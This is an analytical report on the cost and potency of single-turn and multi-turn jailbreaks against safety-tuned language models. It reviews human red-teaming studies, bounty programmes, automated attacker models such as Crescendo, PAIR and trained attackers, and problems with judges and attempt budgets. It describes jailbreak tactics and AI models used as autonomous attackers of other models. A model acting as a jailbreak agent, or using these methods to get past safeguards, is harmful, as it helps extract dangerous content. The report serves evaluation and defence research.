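# The cost of multi-turn jailbreaks and whether single-turn attacks match them against safety-tuned language models

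## What separates a single-turn jailbreak from a multi-turn one, and how is success measured?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model that people use by typing messages. Developers first train the model on a large amount of text. They then train it further on examples and on people's preferences between replies, partly to make it useful and partly to make it decline harmful requests, such as requests for malware. The training that makes it decline is called safety tuning. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, describe the usual outcome as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and does not carry it out.

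A jailbreak is an input or a whole conversation that gets a safety-tuned model, called the target model, to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Some people write jailbreaks to get harmful help, while red teamers write them professionally so that the developer learns of weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

A turn is one user message and the model's reply. A single-turn attack puts the whole jailbreak into the first message of a new conversation, while a multi-turn attack spreads it over several messages in the same conversation. For example, a publisher might train a chatbot never to name the murderer in a new detective novel. A single-turn attacker wraps the question in a story or pretext and sends it once. A multi-turn attacker chats about the characters, then asks where they all were on the night of the murder, and asks who did it only when the chatbot has already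 written most of the answer.

The difference between single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks matters because of the labour involved. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, found that red teamers working in conversation got past defences that automated single-turn attacks had rarely beaten, but people have to write those conversations. If one well-written message worked as often, attackers and anyone testing a model could skip that work.

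Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write a turn of conversation in one line:

rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

Here M is the target model, qₜ the user's message at turn t, and rₜ the reply. Hₜ₋₁ is the history: every earlier message and every earlier reply. A single-turn attack has no history, so the line shrinks to r₁ = M(q₁). Half of the history consists of the model's own words, which a user of an ordinary chat window can influence but cannot edit. That complicates two things researchers like to do with old attacks. Replay sends the user messages from an earlier conversation, unchanged, to a target model, and from the second turn on they may no longer fit the replies that come back. Flattening puts all the user messages into one prompt, and the real replies between them disappear. (*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) mentions a related method, M2S, which rewrites a dialogue as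 a new single-turn prompt.)

### Turns, adaptation and who does the typing

Comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks tend to change more than the number of turns. In Li and colleagues' study, human attackers could hold long conversations and react to every reply, while automated attacks had to succeed with a single message, so the resulting gap can't be attributed to the number of turns alone. About 8% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench tasks took only one turn.

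Multi-turn attacks vary in whether they are adaptive, meaning that each message depends on the target's previous replies. Of the five automated multi-turn attacks that Zhang and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, three generate the whole sequence of messages before the conversation starts, and two generate each message after receiving the last reply. The first three also rework messages that fail, so the distinction between planned and adaptive attacks is not sharp in practice.

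An attacker can also adapt without holding a conversation. In PAIR, a widely used automated attack, an attacker model (a language model that writes the attack messages in place of a person) drafts a prompt, reads the target's reply, and sends an improved draft in a fresh conversation. The target never sees the failed drafts. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) compares PAIR with multi-turn attacks by allowing PAIR five queries to the target and the conversations five turns, so both attackers learn from the same number of replies. The remaining difference is that the target in a multi-turn attack also sees the earlier exchange, and "multi-turn" should refer to this difference. PAIR was also one of the six automated attacks in Li and colleagues' comparison, so "single-turn" there did not always mean a single attempt without feedback.

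### What counts as a success

Testers start from a list of behaviours, each a single harmful task. HarmBench has 510, 400 with text only and 110 with an image. They range from cybercrime to harassment, and 100 of the text tasks include a passage of context, which makes it nearly impossible to get the same help from a search engine. Researchers seldom use the full list. Li and colleagues used 240 behaviours and left out the copyright tasks, while Zhang and colleagues used 159. Two success rates reported on HarmBench may therefore be based on different tasks.

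Some lists of test prompts include harmless questions, and a model that answers those has not revealed anything harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined an earlier set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found questions such as how to do well on adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten prompts about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built their list of 313 prompts to avoid this problem. The main commercial models refuse every prompt, and a person with internet access could write a good answer to each within an hour, so a reader can check whether a reply is right.

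A judge, usually a program but sometimes a person, then decides whether each reply counts as harmful compliance. The crudest programs search the reply for stock refusal phrases and record a success when they find none. HarmBench supplies a better judge, a language model trained to answer yes or no to whether the reply carries out the behaviour. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of behaviours for which the judge records a success or, in a replay study, the share of replayed conversations. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is slightly misleading, because a behaviour normally counts once no matter how many attacks on it failed along the way.

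StrongREJECT's judge gives a grade between 0 and 1. A language model reads the request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores nothing. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness becomes 0.75 and 0.5, and scores 0.625.

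An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the choice of judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, using 50 requests and three small open models. The attack's ASR was 96.0% according to a keyword judge and 2.7% according to a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions. When they read the replies selected from one of the target models, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

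Souly and colleagues compared automated judges with five paid labellers, who rated 1,361 replies on a scale rescaled to 0 to 1. The keyword judge overrated the replies by 0.48 on average, while HarmBench's yes-or-no classifier was off by 0.013 and StrongREJECT by 0.012. So a yes-or-no judge can be about right on average if it looks for harmful content and not just the absence of an apology. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) adds that judges that split the decision into parts, including StrongREJECT, agree better with human labels than judges that ask for one overall verdict, even when both use the same language model.

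Conversations are harder to judge than single replies. The target may refuse the last request after supplying most of the content earlier, so the verdict can depend on whether the judge reads only the final reply or the whole exchange. Judges also disagree about partial answers. Zhang and colleagues rescored attacks that had already been judged, this time requiring three judges to agree. Against GPT-4o, the attack success rate of one multi-turn attack, Foot-In-The-Door, fell from 86.8% to 17.6%, while the rate for another, Crescendo, fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%.

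Using the same judge throughout does not make success rates fully comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge's mistakes are mostly missed successes on one model and mostly false alarms on the other, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The same can happen when comparing two kinds of attack on one model.

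### How often, and how bad

"Potency" covers both how often an attack works and how harmful the answer is when it does, and an attack can do well on one but not the other. Souly and colleagues distinguish a model's willingness to answer from its capability to answer well. They suspected that many jailbreaks increase willingness but reduce capability, and tested this with 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained to drop its safety tuning. Dolphin answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, so any fall in its score had to come from lost capability. The jailbreaks that were best at getting safety-tuned models to stop refusing tended to lower both the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's scores on 171 ordinary exam questions.

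An ASR from a yes-or-no judge leaves out the second part of potency, which is how useful the answers are. An average StrongREJECT score includes usefulness but combines it with how often the attack succeeds, so 0.5 could mean full answers to half the behaviours or half-useful answers to all of them. A comparison of low-effort and high-effort jailbreaks needs both numbers, because a low-effort attack that yields vague answers has not matched a high-effort one that yields exact answers.

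### Trying again

An attacker who fails can try again. Let p be the probability that one attempt on a behaviour succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one carries no information about the next, then all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Whatever remains is the chance of at least one success:

P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

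If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.2 and the attacker makes N = 5 independent attempts, all five fail with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once about 67% of the time.

This makes ASRs nearly meaningless without the budget, meaning the messages, restarts, tokens, money or hours an attacker may use on one behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 replies per request to pick from, while the other had only one. Even with a 1% chance of success per try, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 98%. They then sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each to Llama 2 7B at a setting that makes its replies highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply passed the judge. An earlier evaluation,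 which used a slightly different judge, reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model.

Budgets also distort comparisons among multi-turn attacks. Zhang and colleagues ran the attacks once with their original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target, then again with at most 10 exchanges and no restarts. Against GPT-4o, ActorBreaker's success rate fell from 64.8% to 30.8%, while Crescendo's rose from 74.2% to 79.3%. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) include the attempt budget and the stopping rule among the things a safety test must state, because without them readers cannot tell success per attempt from success over many attempts.

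However, the formula usually overestimates success, because people tend to apply it to the average success rate over a whole list, and behaviours differ in difficulty. Suppose each attempt succeeds 40% of the time on half the behaviours and never on the other half. The average p is still 0.2, but after five attempts on each behaviour the attacker has broken 92% of the first half and none of the second, or 46% overall, compared with the 67% the formula gives. Relative to the average, the attempts are correlated, since a failure suggests that the behaviour is one of the hard ones and that the next attempt will probably fail too.

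Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in repeated attacks on 159 HarmBench prompts. Success on each prompt rose as the formula predicts. For most models, overall success rose far more slowly because a few prompts had tiny success rates. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the power law they fitted, but also attributes the curve's shape to differences between prompts.

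Attempts on a single behaviour can also be correlated. Ten rewordings of one idea will probably all fail if the safety tuning covers that idea. In the extreme case, the attempts are copies, as when the same prompt is sent repeatedly under HarmBench's standard set-up, which makes the target's output deterministic. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that the many stored replies in one arm of its experiment were "one attempt replicated", and recommends counting the distinct replies before trusting any figure for N attempts.

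Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks a random 2% of harmless replies as successful jailbreaks, then 50 attempts at a behaviour the target never performs have a 64% chance of producing at least one recorded success.

With those cautions, the formula allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of attack. Five fresh prompts and one five-turn conversation use the same number of messages. If each prompt works 20% of the time, the conversation has to work 67% of the time to match them, or 46% on the half-hard list above. An attacker who learns from each refusal might do better than the formula predicts, since p would rise from one attempt to the next. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a test of this, in which an attacker model had ten rounds at each of 100 requests and could see the results of its earlier rounds. In the first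 experiments, it did no better than ten independent repeats of its opening round.

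## How much human work does a multi-turn jailbreak take?

The claim that people can use conversation to get past defences that stop automated prompts comes mainly from an August 2024 study by Li and colleagues. They worked at Scale AI, which does commercial red teaming, so they could use professional red teamers, while most researchers rely on programs. They also recorded how long the successful attacks took, so we can estimate roughly how much work a multi-turn jailbreak takes.

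### The Scale AI study

The red teamers worked through a chat window, as an ordinary customer would. They could not look inside the model, edit its earlier replies, or write the opening words of its next one. They could talk for as many turns as they liked and choose among three temperature settings, which control how random the output is. Most had already tested at least three leading language models before release.

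For each behaviour, one red teamer had up to 30 minutes to attempt a jailbreak, then rated the attempt as failed, partly successful or fully successful. After a partial success, a second red teamer started from scratch without seeing the first attempt. After a plain failure, nobody else tried. A reviewer checked every claimed full success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red teamer tried and a second reviewer checked the result. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged the conversations that the reviewers had approved, so it could remove successes but not add them.

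Li and colleagues ran this procedure on 240 HarmBench behaviours against four defences, all built on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. Two of the defences, RR and CYGNET, use "circuit breaking", which disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. LAT (latent adversarial training) disturbs the model's internal activity during training and teaches it to stay safe despite this. DERTA trains the model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. None of the four had a guard model, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe.

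For comparison, the team ran six automated attacks on the three openly available defences and counted a behaviour as broken if any of the six succeeded. The human attackers succeeded on 51.7% of behaviours against RR, while the automated attacks together succeeded on 8.3%. Against LAT, the figures were 75.4% and 10.0%. DERTA was weak against both kinds of attack, at 87.9% and 68.3%.

The human success rate against CYGNET was 70.4%. The automated figure of 0% comes from the developers' own paper, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly because the developers may have given the model different standing instructions. The 70.4% excludes 17 behaviours that red teamers broke by continuing the conversation after the circuit breaker fired, which the API allowed. Including them would raise the rate to 77.5%.

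The team released 537 successful conversations as a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ). They contain 2,912 user messages, or about 5.4 each. The success rates above imply 685 successes on HarmBench alone, so at least 148 are missing from the release. Li and colleagues say they removed sensitive and export-controlled material. They also withheld the model's replies, according to the dataset's page, so anyone who reuses a conversation has only the user's side.

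### Counting the failures

A successful attack took 13.9 minutes on average against RR, 17.3 against LAT, 12.6 against DERTA and 16.5 against CYGNET. These averages understate the work involved because they leave out the time red teamers spent on behaviours they never broke. The time limit also keeps the averages down, since every attempt ended by 30 minutes and no average could exceed that, however strong the defence.

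A better measure of cost is all the time spent attacking, divided by the number of successes. Let s be the share of behaviours that red teamers broke, a the average minutes for a success, and f the average minutes spent on a failure. Then

minutes per success = a + f × (1 − s) / s

The second term is the time spent on failed attempts for each success. On RR, the red teamers broke 124 of the 240 behaviours, which took 124 × 13.9 = 1,724 minutes. If each of the 116 failures used the full 30 minutes, they would add 3,480 minutes. The total would then be 5,204 minutes, or about 42 minutes per success, which is about three times the published average of 13.9 minutes.

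The same calculation gives the following figures for all four defences. The last column assumes that each failure took the full time of two red teamers instead of one.

| Defence | Behaviours broken, of 240 | Average minutes for a success | Minutes per success, failures at 30 minutes | Minutes per success, failures at 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 124 | 13.9 | 42 | 70 |
| LAT | 181 | 17.3 | 27 | 37 |
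| DERTA | 211 | 12.6 | 17 | 21 |
| CYGNET | 169 | 16.5 | 29 | 42 |

RR has the second-shortest average time for a successful jailbreak, but it takes the most time per success when failed attempts are counted. Li and colleagues remark that average time does not track the success rate, and the missing failures are probably a large part of the reason. One red teamer reported that breaking CYGNET took an extra 10 to 15 minutes on average, apparently compared with DERTA. That fits the figures that include failures, which differ by about 12 minutes for those two defences, better than the published averages, which differ by only about 4.

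Thirty minutes per failure is an assumption and could be too high or too low. Some red teamers may have given up early, and if failures on RR took only 15 minutes, the time per success would fall to 28 minutes. GPT-4o also accepted only 88.4% of the RR conversations that reviewers had approved, so roughly 16 of the 116 attacks counted as failures had satisfied a human reviewer. If those took as long as the successes did, the time per success is 40 minutes instead of 42.

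Behaviours that went to a second or third red teamer could have taken 60 or 90 minutes. Some successes also built on another person's partial success, and the averages may not include that person's time. The calculation excludes reviewers' time and the extra attempts on CYGNET to find out which behaviours could be elicited before the circuit breaker triggered. For RR, 30 to 70 minutes per success seems reasonable. Across all four defences, the 30-minute assumption implies about 309 hours of attacking.

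A second experiment shows how misleading the time for a successful jailbreak can be. Li and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B on 43 biology questions whose answers could help someone make a weapon. The model had undergone "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge instead of teaching the model to refuse. The red teamers had no technical training in the subject and found the 30-minute limit too short, so the researchers dropped it, let them choose their questions, and stopped after 240 hours in total.

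The average successful submission took 20.5 minutes. But the success rate was lower than on any of the HarmBench defences, so the red teamers succeeded on at most 22 of the 43 questions. Overall, they spent at least 10.9 hours per success, about 32 times the average for a successful submission. Their success rate was still 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. However, this experiment is weaker evidence about safety tuning than the first one, because the red teamers may have spent much of the time on questions that the model could no longer answer.

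### What an hour costs

Bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses, give a rough price for this labour. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran through the bounty company HackerOne. It offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out $95,000 in total. The team estimated from usage logs that participants worked about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). That comes to about $20 an hour, or $13 to $29 across the interval. The team used participants' own reports of their hours to calibrate the estimate. They warn that the hours estimate may be too high, in which case the true rate was above $20.

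At $20 an hour, a successful jailbreak costs about $14 in labor against RR and less than $6 against DERTA. The 309 hours of work on HarmBench would cost around $6,200, and the work on biology questions would cost at least $220 for each question successfully jailbroken.

These are low estimates for professional work. A bounty pays only for results, so a participant can work for weeks and receive nothing. Nobody who depended on the income would accept that risk for an average of $20 an hour. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) assumes that an expert who checks reports of software vulnerabilities costs $100 to $250 an hour, including overheads. At that rate, a success on RR would cost $70 to $175. The rate is an assumption about a related trade, so it is best treated as a rough upper figure.

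Whether $14 or $175 is a lot depends on who is paying. Someone who wants one dangerous answer can easily spend an afternoon on it. A developer who wants to test 240 behaviours on every new version of a model, and after every change to its safety tuning, needs about 60 to 90 hours of attacks each time under the 30-minute assumption, not counting review. Li and colleagues describe human red teaming as "orders of magnitude more costly" than automated attacks, and suspect that this is why most developers of defences had tested only against automated attacks.

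### People, programs and turns

The Scale AI study does not establish that multi-turn attacks are stronger than single-turn ones, because Li and colleagues compared people using several turns with programs using one. They did not test people restricted to a single turn or programs that held a conversation. (They wanted to include Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, but its code was not yet public.) The gap of 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points on the three open defences could therefore come from the number of turns, from the use of human attackers, or from both.

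Red teamers used more than one turn in 91.6% of their successful HarmBench attacks and 85.7% of their successful biology attacks. This is the strongest evidence that the extra turns matter, but it only shows how the red teamers chose to work. Nobody asked them to be brief, and they developed their tactics in dozens of commercial projects where they could converse freely. Someone who gets an answer on the fourth message might have gotten it on the first with a better-written message.

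Li and colleagues sorted the successful conversations into seven types by their main tactic. One tactic, asking a series of questions that look harmless separately but add up to a harmful request, needs several turns by definition. Others fit into one message, such as disguising the harmful words, setting the request inside a story or simply asking directly. Red teamers recorded only one main tactic per conversation, so the labels cannot show how much the surrounding turns contributed.

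People also had advantages unrelated to the number of turns. They could understand why a reply had failed and think of something different. Several described learning what triggered a defence in one conversation, then using that knowledge in a new one. A person limited to single messages could do this just as well. People could also change the temperature and send any number of messages within the half hour, and a second or third person worked on some behaviours. The programs ran on HarmBench's default settings, although two of the six had their own advantage because they could use the model's weights.

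Feedback from the target did not make up the difference. PAIR, which redrafts its prompt after each reply, was the best single program on both RR and LAT, but it reached only 5.4% on RR and 5.8% on LAT. Either PAIR's attacker model was much worse than a professional at using the replies, or the target's memory of the conversation matters a great deal, but the study's results do not show which.

The judging rules were stricter for the humans than for the programs, so lenient judging does not explain the gap. GPT-4o could overturn the humans' successes but not add any. For the programs, it picked out replies that looked harmful, and human reviewers then checked those. The team compared GPT-4o's verdicts on the programs' replies with human labels, including labels for a random 100 of the replies it had called harmless. They found no harmful reply that it had missed, so the programs probably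 did not lose successes because of GPT-4o's judging.

Li and colleagues say that their results are not a one-to-one comparison with automated attacks and do not show that human red teaming is superior. They add that an analysis controlling for cost might come out differently. They also note that the group of red teamers changed over time, with at least six per defence, so differences in skill could affect the comparison between defences. However, a real attacker could take more than 30 minutes and would usually care about a few behaviours, not 240.

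The study is good evidence that defences that looked nearly perfect against automated attacks often fail against skilled people with half an hour. To test the separate claim about turns, the most useful addition would be to give the same red teamers the same half hour, let them start as many new conversations as they liked, and count only the first reply in each. Li and colleagues suggest restricting people to a single turn as future work.

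### Effort against newer systems

The four defences of 2024 were research projects on a small model. Since then, developers of the largest commercial models have added guard models and paid people to attack the whole system. Most of the published figures concern universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most of the harmful requests in a subject, such as biological weapons. That is a harder target than Li and colleagues' red teamers had.

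The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives the clearest sign that jailbreaks are taking more effort. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two leading systems released six months apart and found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. The earlier system took an expert 10 minutes to jailbreak with an attack that was already public. The later one required a new attack and more than 7 hours, about 40 times the effort. The institute does not name the systems, and it found large differences between developers, so the six months between releases may not fully explain the gap.

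The effort needed for jailbreaks on other subjects has risen much less. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, Davies (2025) puts the time needed at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. By 2026, at least one other subject had strong protection. The institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of the safeguards against malicious hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

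An attacker who spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak can then use it for further requests with almost no extra work. After the tenth behaviour, this averages less time per behaviour than spending 42 minutes on each one. The difference matters most to someone who needs many answers, such as a person following a long technical process. For someone who wants a single answer, the two figures aren't directly comparable because they measure different tasks.

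Anthropic's bounty programmes provide the longest record of hours worked. In the first, 183 of the 405 people invited were active, averaging about 26 hours each. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. This was partly because Sharma and colleagues had set the guard models so strictly that the system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, too much for a commercial product.

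In a public challenge in February 2025, Anthropic invited researchers to attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by guard models. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000, but only one used a fully universal jailbreak. Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated system, according to its announcement, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

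In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four generations of Anthropic's guard models. They count an attack as high-risk if it gets useful answers to more than five of eight target questions, and as universal if it gets answers to all eight. For individual attacks, the table lists the hours it took to discover them.

| Guard models | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Hours to discover |
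|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 27 on average for the four universal ones |
| Exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with the prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 100 for the one universal attack |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 33 on average for the high-risk attacks |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 30 for the one high-risk attack |

The hours did not increase steadily, and an attack on the newest system took about as long to discover as one on the oldest. But like Li and colleagues' averages, these figures cover only successful attacks. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk attack, so the 30-hour figure understates the work needed to find it by a factor of 58. At the earlier programme's rate of $20 an hour, those 1,736 hours would have cost about $35,000.

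The number of attacks found per attempt is better evidence that jailbreaking has become harder. Participants found 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts on the three newer systems, while about 19 would be expected at the older system's rate. The counts are small, and Anthropic changed the bounty terms and the questions along the way, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Bounty participants are also not the most capable attackers. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks of the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

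A search may also fail to find a jailbreak because it was too weak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) lists no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any subject, with either random or expert-guided search, although the UK institute had found one for hacking in six hours. Both results may be right, because OpenAI updated the safeguards after the institute's test. The leaderboard found many universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5, which also suggests that the effort depends heavily on the developer.

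Human effort has risen from minutes to hours, and sometimes to hundreds of hours, for the subjects that a few developers defend most heavily. Safety tuning probably accounts for only a small part of this increase. Sharma and colleagues re-ran a sample of the prompts from their bounty programme on several versions of the system. The prompts succeeded 16% of the time on a model without safety tuning, 14% with it, and 0.5% once guard models checked both inputs and outputs. The first figure is low because participants had often changed the meaning of the questions to get past the guard models, so this was an imperfect test of safety tuning. Still, the result is consistent with the UK institute's explanation that the strongest systems improved after companies added further layers of protection.

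None of these programmes reports its hours separately for single-turn and multi-turn attacks. In Sharma and colleagues' survey, participants mentioned gradually escalating conversations, but also role-play, encoded text and ready-made templates. The hours therefore measure the effort a person needs to break a system by any available means. Some participants also used other language models to help develop their attacks, so the hours are not purely human work.

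## Do automated attackers make multi-turn jailbreaks cheap?

Red teamers spend their time reading replies and deciding what to type next, and a language model can do both. In an automated multi-turn attack, a program gives an attacker model the harmful request and some general instructions, and the attacker model writes a first message. The program sends this message to the target model and returns the reply to the attacker model, which writes the next message. After each reply, a judge, usually another language model, rates how far the target has complied. The program stops when the judge records a success or the attack reaches a preset limit. A person writes the program and instructions once and can then run them on hundreds of harmful requests.

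A judge inside this loop can inflate the results, because the attack stops at the first reply the judge wrongly accepts. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore rescores every attack with the same outside judges, although a few of the attacks it tests already use one of those judges internally.

### From Crescendo to trained attackers

Russinovich and colleagues introduced Crescendo in 2024, and many later papers use it as a baseline. It starts with harmless-looking messages and gradually moves towards the harmful request. A person writes one set of instructions with a few examples, and the attack reuses it for every behaviour. *Exploring Straightforward Conversational Red-Teaming* (2024) found that off-the-shelf models could carry out multi-turn attacks, that extra turns added little after the third or fourth, and that models with weaker safety tuning tended to make better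 attackers. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (2024) reported higher success than Crescendo on every target, using little compute. In XTeaming (2025), a language model plans the conversation instead of a person.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer, made the set-up simpler still. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four of them the same written instructions and let each hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models about 70 harmful requests. Nobody intervened after that. A reply counted as a success only if it got the top harm score, reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The team reports an overall success rate of 97.14% and concludes that jailbreaking has become inexpensive and open to non-experts.

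The 97.14% figure means that 68 of the 70 requests got a top-scoring reply from at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target, not that a single conversation has a 97.14% chance of working. Rates for individual attackers ranged from 12.86% for Qwen3 235B, which often revealed its plan or confused its role with the target's, to 90% for DeepSeek-R1. Even these rates seem to count a request as a success if any of the nine targets complied, because the confidence intervals fit a sample of 70 requests rather than 630 conversations. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply to only 2 of the 70 requests across all four attackers. The claim about non-experts therefore holds only for some targets.

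An attacker model's own safety tuning can also hinder its attacks. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) had three recent models try to persuade each other to write essays against scientific or historical consensus, such as creationism or Holocaust denial. The attackers succeeded in 155 of 540 five-turn conversations. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B would not ask for a Holocaust denial essay in its opening message. Grok 4.20 always asked for one but was the least successful attacker of the three.

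Paying for a larger attacker model did not reliably help either. Nogueira and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3.5, from 4 billion to 397 billion parameters, against the same target, and all three succeeded in 27% or 28% of conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 40% as the attacker. These essays require little specialist knowledge, so a small attacker might do worse on technical behaviours.

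By 2026, the main complaint about automated attacks was that people still supplied most of the ideas. In *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) object that most earlier systems depend on hand-designed tactics and that those that are trained need laborious data collection. Their system tries attacks on a stand-in model and stores general descriptions of those that worked.

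Another approach trains the attacker model by reinforcement learning. The model tries many messages, and training reinforces the ones that draw harmful replies. *SEMA* (2026) reports that the main part of this training took around ten hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, plus $19.17 for the model that scored the replies. The person running the training supplies a list of harmful requests and no example conversations. But designing the training takes expertise. In Feng and colleagues' early runs, the attacker learned either to stop after one message or never to stop, and several changes to the reward failed to fix this.

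Training the attacker makes the most difference on the newest models. Feng and colleagues tested attacks on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra using 159 HarmBench behaviours. Crescendo succeeded on 3.8% and XTeaming on 6.3%, the highest rate among the eight untrained attacks they ran. Their own attacker reached 38.4%, but only after they trained it against Astra itself. A version trained against the small Llama 3.1 8B reached 80.5% on GPT-4o, but that success did not carry over to the best-defended models. Training against the target does not guarantee success either, since another learned attacker that the team trained against Astra reached only 3.8%.

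### Equal budgets and stricter judges

Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to compare multi-turn attacks under the same budget and judges. They ran five attacks (Crescendo, XTeaming, Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and Foot-In-The-Door) with the same attacker model on 159 HarmBench behaviours against four targets.

The large budget allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target and the small one at most 10. Conversations could not exceed five turns under either, so the other exchanges went on retries and, with the large budget, fresh starts. The results for two of the targets, in percent of behaviours, with the attack's own judge and with three judges in agreement, were:

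| Target | Attack | 50 exchanges, own judge | 10 exchanges, own judge | 50 exchanges, three judges | 10 exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4o | XTeaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o | Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4o | ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
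| GPT-5 | Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5 | XTeaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 | Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5 | ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5 | Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |

Some attacks get much of their success from repeated tries. XTeaming's success rate on GPT-5 falls from 56.6% under the large budget, which allows ten plans per behaviour, to 31.8% under the small budget, which allows one. Crescendo's rate on GPT-4o is five points higher under the small budget, but with 159 behaviours, chance could easily produce that difference.

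The judge matters even more for Foot-In-The-Door, which loses about four in five of its recorded successes on GPT-4o when three judges must agree. On GPT-5, the two controls together cut Chain of Attack's success rate from 81.1% to 11.3%, putting it behind Crescendo, which falls from 24.1% to 18.3%. With both controls, XTeaming leads on GPT-5 with 25.2%, and Crescendo leads on GPT-4o with 67.3%.

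The controls are imperfect. All three judges are GPT-4o with different instructions, so the check does not detect a mistake that GPT-4o makes under all three. The cap also applies only to exchanges with the target. Chain of Attack can draft several versions of a message before it sends one, so attacks allowed the same number of exchanges can cost quite different amounts to run.

Attack rankings also depend on which replies the judge scores. GOAT has no judge to stop it when it succeeds, so it often continues after getting a harmful reply. When Feng and colleagues scored only the last reply, GOAT succeeded on 17.6% of HarmBench behaviours against GPT-4o and Crescendo on 43.4%. When they counted a success in any of the first ten turns, GOAT rose to 64.2% and Crescendo to 49.1%. An attacker can use a harmful reply from any turn, provided that a person or a program notices it.

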